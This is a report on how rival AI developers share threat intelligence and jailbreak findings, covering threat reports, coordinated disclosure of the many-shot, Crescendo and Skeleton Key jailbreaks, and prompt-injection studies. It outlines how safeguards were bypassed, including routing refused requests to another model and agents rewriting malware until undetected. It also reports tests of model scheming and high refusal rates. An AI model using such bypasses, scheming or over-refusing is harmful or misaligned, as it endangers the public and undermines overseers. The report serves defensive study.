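# How rival AI developers share misuse intelligence and vulnerability findings

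## What AI developers learn about misuse, and why it matters to their rivals

Frontier developers are the companies that train and operate the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, and a handful of others compete with them. Each company can see how people use its own models but almost nothing of what happens on a competitor's. Since 2024 some of them have shared part of what they see with each other, mainly which hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they have banned from their services and which techniques get past a model's safeguards. They do this through private warnings and through threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse that a developer found and stopped. Since March 2025 they have also done it under a voluntary agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry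 non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How a developer finds out

Most of what a developer knows about misuse comes from its own account records. People use ChatGPT or Claude over the internet, so the company receives their requests and can tie them to an email address, a network connection and the hours at which an account is active. Threat actors, people or groups who try to use or attack a system for harm, sometimes reveal a surprising amount in these records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, that posed as ordinary Americans on social media. Its members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, including one on how to keep Facebook from detecting their accounts.

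Staff could not read all of this traffic, so developers run automated filters, called classifiers, on requests and answers. Anthropic also uses software that summarises conversations in bulk to reveal patterns of misuse. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as these filters or a model's trained refusal to write a ransom note.

Human investigators then take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its team reviews the activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and uses the lessons to improve the filters. When relevant, the team also tells governments, security partners or the public. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those on which it had enough detail.

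Much of what a threat actor asks for looks ordinary, which makes investigators' work harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that can be innocent or part of a fraud. OpenAI's staff therefore look at patterns of behaviour rather than single messages. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, users filed about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, and the company reversed about 1,700, or roughly 3%. That percentage is a poor guide to the true error rate, since not everyone with a grievance appeals, but the reversals do mean that an account one company flags to another may belong to an innocent user.

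AI developers also learn about misuse from outside sources. Security firms that track hacking groups publish indicators, which are traces of an attacker that other companies can search for. OpenAI made such a match in 2025, when it found that someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages, the fake emails that hackers use to steal passwords.

Independent researchers report flaws to developers. Many of these are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. For example, a user who is refused a phishing email might get it by rewording the request. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, such as a fixed passage of text that gets a model to answer questions about malware, poisons and fraud.

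Reports of such flaws tend to stay with the organisation that receives them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the recipients did not pass reports on by default. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to report it to all five, and each asks for different information.

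### Why the findings carry over

Misuse findings matter to rivals partly because the same people use several companies' models. In 2024 OpenAI removed an influence operation it called A2Z. Anthropic later published an account of an operation it had removed from Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor, crediting Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection. Axios, in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), took the overlap as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools.

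Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used relay software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and another that tried a script for opening and cancelling premium accounts automatically. Banning accounts does little to stop such a group if it can keep getting new ones. Detecting the relay by its network traces may work better, and Google advised providers to look for them. A provider that has learned to recognise one relay probably has information its competitors could use immediately.

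Criminals also get access to AI models by stealing credentials. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor who tricked one AI vendor's testing system into handing over the vendor's access keys for several providers' models. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days from the same infrastructure. The theft from one vendor was a security problem for every provider whose keys it held.

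These cases are hand-picked. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse, so they show that some threat actors use several providers but not how many do. Warnings between developers also can't cover every model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help and that the wider effort used AI models, many of them Chinese, on local machines. There is no rival security team to warn about misuse of a locally run model, because the people misusing it are also the people running it.

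The other reason is that some jailbreaks work on models from different companies, which researchers call transfer. (A "universal" jailbreak is one that works on many kinds of request, not necessarily on many models.) In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally, and that it rises when the first model has trained on the second one's answers. This gives developers a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to care about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a competitor's outputs at scale and against the competitor's terms.

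Jailbreaks transfer between models much more often in some tests than in others. *JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreaks developed on a single open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, unchanged, on other models. They worked about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and considerably more often on several open models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. These attacks are related to misuse but distinct from it, because the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, without the user's knowledge. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakly defended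 Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the top-ranked Claude models. The organisers acknowledge that the figures may be inflated, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

*APort Vault* (2026), by contrast, suggests that an attack that beats one model often fails against others. In that test, attackers tried to make AI payment agents send money without permission. Of 2,809 attacks at the middle levels of difficulty, 83 beat at least one of the 14 models. More than half of the 83 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five.

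A developer that receives a warning from a competitor therefore still has to test its own model, and will often find no problem. If jailbreaks follow the pattern seen in the competition, the most useful warnings come from the company whose models are hardest to jailbreak. That company would also benefit least from other companies' warnings, because attacks that work on weaker models seldom work on its own.

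### Names and flaws

Information about who is misusing models calls for different handling from information about the models' flaws. Developers publish the first kind fairly freely. Anthropic's public September 2026 report, for example, included network addresses and the identifiers of chat groups. People with no account records to search can do little harm with a network address. But publication can harm a user whom the company has misidentified, and it can hinder the investigation because the people being investigated read the news. OpenAI described a scam network that removed em dashes from its AI-written text, apparently because online commentators had been treating them as a sign of AI writing.

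A working jailbreak is more dangerous to share because anyone who has the text can use it immediately, against the original model until the developer fixes it and against any other model it works on. Each additional recipient could also leak it. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum gave this as its reason for not making some safety material public, using the term "information hazards" for the harm that can come from spreading true information.

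Dziemian and colleagues were cautious about sharing attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the complete set only to the British and American government AI institutes. They publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model.

However, a warning kept vague to prevent misuse may not give engineers enough detail to act on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the exact model, its version and how the user accessed it, and most reporting forms do not ask for that much detail.

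### Sharing, reporting and response

Sharing information with a rival differs from reporting it to a regulator, though people often use the same words for both. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the two in four ways.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
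|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any harm | After an incident, within a fixed period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, with companies reporting to them | The affected company's own teams and other affected parties |

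The first two columns differ in what triggers them. Reporting starts when an event meets criteria set by a law, regulation or agreement, and it is usually compulsory. Sharing does not require such an event. A developer that voluntarily briefs a government agency about a worrying test result is sharing, even though the recipient is an authority. The FMF also places near-misses and early warning signs under sharing, since they would overwhelm a reporting system but developers can still learn from them. So a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone has abused it is a matter for sharing. If criminals use it and do serious damage, the developer may have to report it to an authority while its security and legal staff work on the response.

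The Frontier Model Forum warned against rules under which taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report, because companies would then share less. The point is reasonable, but the Forum's members would owe the reports and have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. Two days later, in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

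A company can join an agreement to share information with rivals without disclosing how it reports serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), listed OpenAI among the signatories of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement but found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

### A finding on its way to a rival

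In a hypothetical case, filters at a developer called Alder flag an account that keeps asking for help with pieces of what might be a break-in at a hospital. An investigator reads the conversations and finds eleven more accounts that use the same payment card. The users have a jailbreak that works on nearly every kind of harmful request she tests. One of them has also pasted in an answer from a model made by Birch, a rival developer.

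Alder first has to decide whom to tell. The hospital has the strongest claim to be told, so Alder calls it that afternoon. It tells Birch next. The same people may well be using other developers' models, but Alder does not yet want the jailbreak in more hands than necessary. Alder's lawyers separately start working out whether the law requires a report to a regulator.

The investigator also has to decide how much to share. Birch could search its records using only the email and network addresses, without any of the conversations. She leaves out two of the twelve accounts because they could belong to a security consultant with permission to test the hospital's defences. Deciding how much of the jailbreak to share is harder. A one-line description would be enough to alert Birch to a problem, but its engineers would need the full text to reproduce the jailbreak.

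If Alder bans the accounts at once, the group will notice and may move all its work to Birch before anyone there is looking, but warning Birch first gives the group another night of access. Alder sends the addresses at six in the evening and closes the accounts at eight the next morning. It holds back the text of the jailbreak for four days, until its own filters can catch it.

Before Alder sends the text, Birch's head of security promises in writing to use it only for testing and repair, to keep it within a small team and to publish nothing before Alder does. Alder cannot check whether Birch keeps this promise. Birch's team has found three accounts from the list, and within a week it learns that the jailbreak works on Birch's own model about a third of the time. The promise doesn't require Birch to tell Alder about either finding.

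## Joint removal of state-linked accounts, and the public threat reports that followed

The hand-over from Alder to Birch has a real precedent. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut five state-linked hacking groups out of OpenAI's services, after Microsoft supplied the leads. Each company published its own report that day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since regularly published such reports.

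### How the five groups lost their accounts

Microsoft was well placed to start the investigation because its software runs on a large share of the world's office computers, so it sees a lot of hacking from the victims' side. Microsoft wrote in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs. Its security analysts follow known groups from one attack to the next and continually compare the servers and online identities each group uses, which helps them notice when a group tries a new technology.

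In this case the analysts collected data on activity from infrastructure they already attributed to the five groups. They passed the data to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for the same groups among its users. OpenAI found and closed accounts belonging to all five.

Neither company explained how OpenAI made the match. The simplest method would be to search its account records for the addresses and identities on Microsoft's list, much as Birch did with Alder's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) states only that the company's investigators work in a variety of ways, including using its own models to pursue leads. The two companies also did not disclose how many accounts there were, when Microsoft passed on its leads or how long the groups kept their access afterwards. Microsoft did write that the Salmon Typhoon group used AI models "throughout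 2023", so at least one group probably had access for months.

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, with one kind of weather for each country.

| Group | State, according to Microsoft | What the group used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code, writing scripts, drafting text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, fixing code, researching ways to hide running programs |
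| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guard Corps) | Writing app and web code, drafting phishing emails, researching how malware escapes detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts and organisations, understanding published software flaws, writing basic scripts, drafting phishing text |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, writing scripts |

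A search engine, a translator or a junior programmer could have done much of this work. The flaw that Emerald Sleet asked about, for example, had been public since 2022. Some requests were more plainly hostile. Crimson Sandstorm asked for an email to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, and the model refused.

Microsoft described individual requests, although OpenAI held the account records. Either OpenAI sent its findings back or Microsoft could see the requests from the hackers' side. An exchange in both directions seems more likely, and it would have helped Microsoft, whose customers these groups attack, by showing what the groups were working on.

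Because the investigation started from known infrastructure, it found known groups and would have missed hackers who opened their accounts from connections unfamiliar to Microsoft. The announcement therefore doesn't show how many groups besides these five were using ChatGPT at the time.

### Microsoft's promise to other AI providers

Microsoft announced four principles in the same post. It would cut off threat actors it found using its own AI services, exchange information regularly with others in the field, and tell the public what it had done. Under the remaining principle, when Microsoft detects a threat actor using another provider's AI, it "will promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data". The provider can then check the finding itself and act under its own policies.

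Taken literally, Microsoft's promise to notify other AI providers goes well beyond its arrangement with OpenAI, because it covers any provider, including direct competitors such as Google. But Microsoft set no deadline and didn't define "relevant data". The promise applies only when a threat actor is involved, so if Microsoft itself discovered a jailbreak that works on a rival's model, the promise wouldn't require it to tell the rival. Microsoft also promised to tell the public about its actions only "as appropriate", so outsiders don't know how many notices it has sent.

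OpenAI made a weaker commitment that day. It wrote that it regularly exchanges information with industry partners about state-linked misuse, but it did not promise to notify specific companies about specific findings.

The February 2024 case is weak evidence about whether rivals will share misuse intelligence. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was selling access to its models through Microsoft's own cloud service, so misuse of ChatGPT was partly Microsoft's problem, and helping OpenAI also helped protect that investment. Microsoft described the work as protecting "our mutual customers". Google and Anthropic would not have had these reasons to help.

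Each company also had information the other lacked. Microsoft knew the hackers' infrastructure, and OpenAI knew what its users were typing. Two AI developers, by contrast, both hold account records, and a tip between them is useful only if the same people have used both services.

### What investigators have found since

OpenAI concluded in February 2024 that GPT-4, then its best model, offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. It based this on earlier tests with outside security experts, and considered the five groups' behaviour consistent with it. Microsoft had likewise found no significant attack that used the models it monitored closely.

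That assessment held for more than a year. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in 2025 that until Google's report of that January, threat actors had used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. Similarly, by the time of its October 2025 report, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks and mostly found them improving old tactics, according to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*.

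The findings changed in November 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that alter their own behaviour while running. That month, Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI models as "industrial-scale". *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, by Google analyst Larsen (2026), noted the first finding of criminals using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes they developed with AI's help.

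The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 went well beyond Forest Blizzard's requests for help with file handling. One involved Russian-speaking operators whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, another Russian group tracked by Microsoft. The operators used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

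A second group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, used Claude to search the software of network appliances for flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone and using stolen access keys, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

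Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication, which affects what developers can usefully share. If an attacker's agents rebuild its malware each time a security product detects it, an indicator taken from the malware may be useless by the time a rival receives it. Email addresses, payment details and working habits would probably stay useful longer.

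In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, and the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Anthropic used its own records to judge how much AI had helped, and it had no comparison group of attackers working without AI. Even so, the cases are too serious for the 2024 finding to apply to current models.

The effects of influence operations have changed less. Anthropic described nine operations in September, and most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement. The operations with the widest audiences were those that could use existing state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian talking points.

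### What goes into a report and what stays out

OpenAI reported ten cases in June 2025 and eight in February 2026, and has since published shorter reports. Its June 2026 report described two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which spread claims that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Its August report covered a single Russian campaign that promoted a dubious think tank, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The October report covered Russian and Iranian operations. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

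Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then one of more than 140 pages in September 2026. Google published its reports in January and November 2025 and in February and May 2026.

OpenAI's February 2024 post named the groups and the states behind them, and described in a sentence or so what each group had asked for. It did not give the number of accounts, any indicators or any information on detection. OpenAI has since disclosed somewhat more. Its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned five accounts and names the two known Iranian operations whose outlets had carried the accounts' articles and tweets.

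Google draws on a wider range of evidence, including Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Its May 2026 report named groups such as UNC2814 (the prefix marks a group that Google has not yet classified) and outlined their methods. Such reporting can give rivals information that no AI developer's account records contain. But Larsen's main finding, about the AI-assisted exploit, identifies neither the criminals nor the model, so a competitor can't tell from it whether its own model was used.

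Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed of these, and also very uneven. The table compares five of its cases.

| Operation | Accounts banned | Traces published | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots tweets, Kenya | 1 | Hashtags and a marketing persona's name | A tip from OpenAI |
| Russian-run radio propaganda, Central African Republic | 1 | Outlets and Telegram channels | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
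| Fake news for rural voters, Bangladesh | 29 | Script names and output format | "Internal investigations" |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Not given | Web domains, a network address, app identifiers | Not given |
| Bird flu research | Not given | None | Not given |

In most cases a rival learns roughly who the actor was, what it wanted and how it used the model, but usually not how to recognise the same behaviour. Anthropic repeatedly wrote that it had built detections around an operation's "behavioral signature" but didn't describe the signature. It gave no reason, but a published signature would be easy to evade. The people it investigates do test its defences. For example, one group of developers wrote a check to confirm that its software sent forbidden biology questions to a more permissive model instead of Claude.

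Anthropic did explain some of its other omissions. It did not name the institutions or countries in the biology cases because the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents, but it named the chikungunya virus in one case and described avian influenza work in another.

Some details left out of the public reports have been made available in other ways. Anthropic published a sample of the roughly 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency and offered the full list separately. In the dating case, it gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and the tricks that had got the apps through app store review.

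OpenAI and Anthropic also both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which makes their reports easier to compare. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic's analysts would therefore have understood OpenAI's rating of a campaign about technology and tariffs as Category One. OpenAI also noted that this campaign overlapped with one from its October 2025 report, but wrote that the evidence was too thin to establish a connection. A possible link with its uncertainty stated is more useful to a rival than a confident attribution without evidence.

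### Tips from rivals and warnings to them

The Kenyan case is the clearest published example of a tip between real competitors. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, which suggests that someone it had already removed was trying again. Anthropic investigated and found a user who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user also used the same process for shops. Anthropic removed the account and credited OpenAI's tip with prompting the investigation.

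OpenAI had no stake in Anthropic and nothing obvious to gain, so this is better evidence of sharing between rivals than the 2024 announcement. The misuse was minor, as Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and found that it had reached no real audience. Anthropic's published findings had already helped OpenAI in the A2Z case.

Anthropic informed other developers in several more serious cases. The dating apps came from a studio in China that advertised its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, an image model produced the profile pictures, and a small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make video calls.

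The company behind the image model would have seen innocent-looking requests for portraits. Anthropic could not have recognised the fraud from any single conversation either, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. Only someone who knew what the pieces were for could recognise the misuse on the other services, and Anthropic passed its findings to the providers concerned.

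Anthropic also alerted other developers to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application that involved making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The investigation that followed revealed that the platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The competitor's own records would have shown the biology questions but not that another company had turned them down. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected developers and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

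Anthropic did the same in its weapons cases where it found the actors on other platforms. It does not say in any of these accounts what it passed on or whether the recipients found or banned anyone. Its statements are good evidence that it sent warnings, but no evidence of what the warnings achieved.

### What a public report adds to a private message

Microsoft publicly identified some of the websites run by an Iranian influence operation called Storm-2035. OpenAI then reported in *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) that it had banned ChatGPT accounts writing articles for five websites, including some that Microsoft had identified. The accounts had also written comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, Instagram's owner, which confirmed an Iranian connection. In February 2025, OpenAI linked another handful of accounts to the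 same operation.

Microsoft's publication made the first connection possible without anyone at Microsoft having to know that OpenAI was affected. This is the main advantage of a public report. A private warning reaches only the companies the sender thinks to contact, whereas a public report is available to small developers, social media companies and makers of models that anyone can download. It also stays useful for years and gives companies shared names for the groups involved. An investigator who suspects Forest Blizzard can look up everything published on the group, including under its other names, APT28 and Fancy Bear.

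Publication also lets outsiders add to the evidence or challenge it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that after OpenAI exposed the Russian-promoted think tank in August 2026, researchers linked to it said the affiliation was false. A confidential note to Google or Anthropic would not have reached them. Anthropic could attribute the Russian malware operation with more confidence because others had published on Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026 Microsoft had also described how the same operators infected hotel guests' devices through the wifi.

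Public reports are slow, though. Anthropic discovered the dating personas in April 2026 and published the case on 10 September. Some activity in that report dates from December 2025. A rival with the same dating scam on its service that relied on the report would have learned of it about five months after Anthropic did. When an operator returns within days of a ban, only a private message can reach other developers in time to be useful.

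A private message can also include email addresses, payment details and conversation excerpts that a developer would rarely publish, and the recipient can ask questions. It avoids tipping off the people under investigation or publicly naming an innocent user. The companies therefore tend to share findings privately as well as publicly. Anthropic typically sends indicators to partners and publishes an outline, and OpenAI has supplemented its public reports with briefings through the Frontier Model Forum.

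Private messages leave little for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) states that the company publishes to help the industry, governments and the public identify foreign operations. Readers can judge whether the report's contents serve that aim, but they can't examine OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan account, which they know about only because Anthropic chose to mention it.

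## Warning rivals about a new jailbreak before publishing it

Microsoft's February 2024 promise covered threat actors, not flaws in other companies' models, but within a few months both Microsoft and Anthropic were warning rivals about jailbreaks. They were borrowing from coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling everyone else.

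### How software makers handle a flaw

A researcher who finds a security hole in, for example, a web browser reports it privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. The researcher then agrees to an embargo, a period of silence that traditionally lasts a few months, while the company writes a patch. After the company releases the patch, the researcher publishes an account of the flaw and takes the credit. The embargo has an end date so that the company can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

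Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and its policy for reporting them follows this pattern. It sets deadlines for the software's maintainers and, once a patch is available, generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or if defenders need them to stop an attack. Fixes often lag well behind reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

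When one flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can help. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken in reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, describe this work in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026). Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and think AI needs a similar coordinator.

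### Why a jailbreak fits the procedure badly

A software patch usually corrects an identifiable mistake in the code, and engineers can test whether it worked. A jailbreak exploits how a model has learned to respond to language, and often an ability that its users want. The developer can train the model to refuse or put a filter in front of it, but these measures may only make the jailbreak work less often, so someone has to decide how low the success rate must fall before an embargo can end. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allowed for a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix.

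Jailbreak fixes reach users faster than fixes to ordinary software. ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their developers or cloud partners control, so a new filter can protect every user at once, without a 30-day wait for people to install it. A developer that releases a model for download, as Meta did with Llama 3, can't change the copies people already have.

A single jailbreak may work on half a dozen companies' models, and each company has to test and fix its own. If the embargo lasts until the slowest company has finished, the public waits a long time to learn of the problem, and some companies may never finish. Ending it when the fastest has finished leaves the other companies' users exposed. Some jailbreaks are also hard to keep secret, because they are so simple that a skilled reader could reconstruct them from a one-sentence description.

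### The warnings of 2024

Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* on 2 April 2024. The paper describes a jailbreak that exploits the very long texts newer models can take in, and that worked on Anthropic's own models and other companies'. Anthropic wrote that it had "briefed other AI developers about this vulnerability in advance" and had confidentially shared the details with many "fellow researchers" at universities and competing AI companies. It didn't name the companies or say how much notice they had received. The phrase "fellow researchers" suggests that at least some of the warnings went through personal contacts, so a developer whose staff knew nobody at Anthropic may have heard nothing.

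Anthropic then published the technique, with a paper giving the technical details and what it had learned about defences. Limiting the length of requests would have prevented the jailbreak entirely, but customers valued long requests. Training the model to refuse only meant that attackers needed longer prompts to get harmful answers. Screening and modifying requests before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic had put some defences in place by the time it published and was still working on others.

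Software researchers normally wait for a patch before publishing a flaw, so Anthropic explained why it hadn't. It hoped that other researchers would help find a fix, and it wanted developers to get used to sharing such flaws openly. It also thought that someone else would soon discover the jailbreak, because it was simple and researchers had already studied shorter versions. That last reason is a good argument for a short embargo, since secrecy protects little if attackers are about to find the flaw anyway. Anthropic also reasoned that the models of the time did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, but this reason has weakened considerably. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a comparable jailbreak should now stay private for longer.

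Microsoft also warned other companies that spring about Crescendo, a jailbreak that spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Microsoft wrote that it had "quickly shared" its technical findings so that those companies could check whether their models were vulnerable and respond as they saw fit. Microsoft's own filters had missed the jailbreak because no single message looked harmful. They did much better when Microsoft gave them the whole conversation, even without any other improvement. A rival that already had filters could probably have used that lesson immediately.

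The most detailed of these disclosures concerned Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets a model to loosen its own safety rules. Microsoft described it in June 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024). Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the jailbreak worked in April and May 2024 tests on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. The models complied fully with requests on subjects including explosives, biological weapons and self-harm, adding only a warning. OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted unless the tester used a route normally open only to software developers.

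Microsoft told the affected companies before publication and helped them work out how to respond. It gave no dates, but testing began in April and the post appeared in June, so the companies had at most about three months' notice of the results, and possibly much less. Microsoft had also briefly mentioned the jailbreak, under the name "Master Key", in a talk at its Build conference. It did not say whether the other companies knew about it before the talk.

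The post named all seven models and included an example of the jailbreak. Microsoft also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its free toolkit for testing AI systems. This let developers too small to get a private warning check their own models, but it also let anyone try the jailbreak on other developers' models. Microsoft had already updated its Copilot assistants and Azure cloud filters, and it recommended several of its security products to customers. The post was partly advertising, since it listed competitors' failures alongside Microsoft's remedies, although the models it named included some from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. Microsoft did not report whether Meta, Google or the others had fixed the problem by the time it published.

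The Frontier Model Forum also helped pass on such warnings. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it mentioned Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports, and wrote that it had "facilitated responsible notification of researcher counterparts in other firms". This confirms that staff at other companies heard about the findings through an organised route, but not when they heard. The Forum described these contacts as "preliminary briefings of key lessons from member firm publications", which could mean a warning before publication or a discussion afterwards. It didn't name the jailbreaks, so many-shot jailbreaking may or may not have been among them.

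The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement later gave its members a more formal way to exchange such findings, but it had a narrower reach than Microsoft's warning. Mistral and Cohere were both on the Skeleton Key list, but neither is a Forum member, so a member that relied on the Forum alone would have missed them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The tests covered jailbreaks and misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

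OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which Anthropic tested in turn. All six models were already available to the public. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models' trained behavior, and a filter might have stopped a member of the public who tried the same jailbreak.

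| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from the user | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Following the operator's instructions when the user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more things up |
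| Scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse |

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from these comparisons. In the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts on Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, because attacks tuned to one company's model can miss another's weak points. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. A company that shares failures from an automated test with a rival could therefore be reporting some that never happened.

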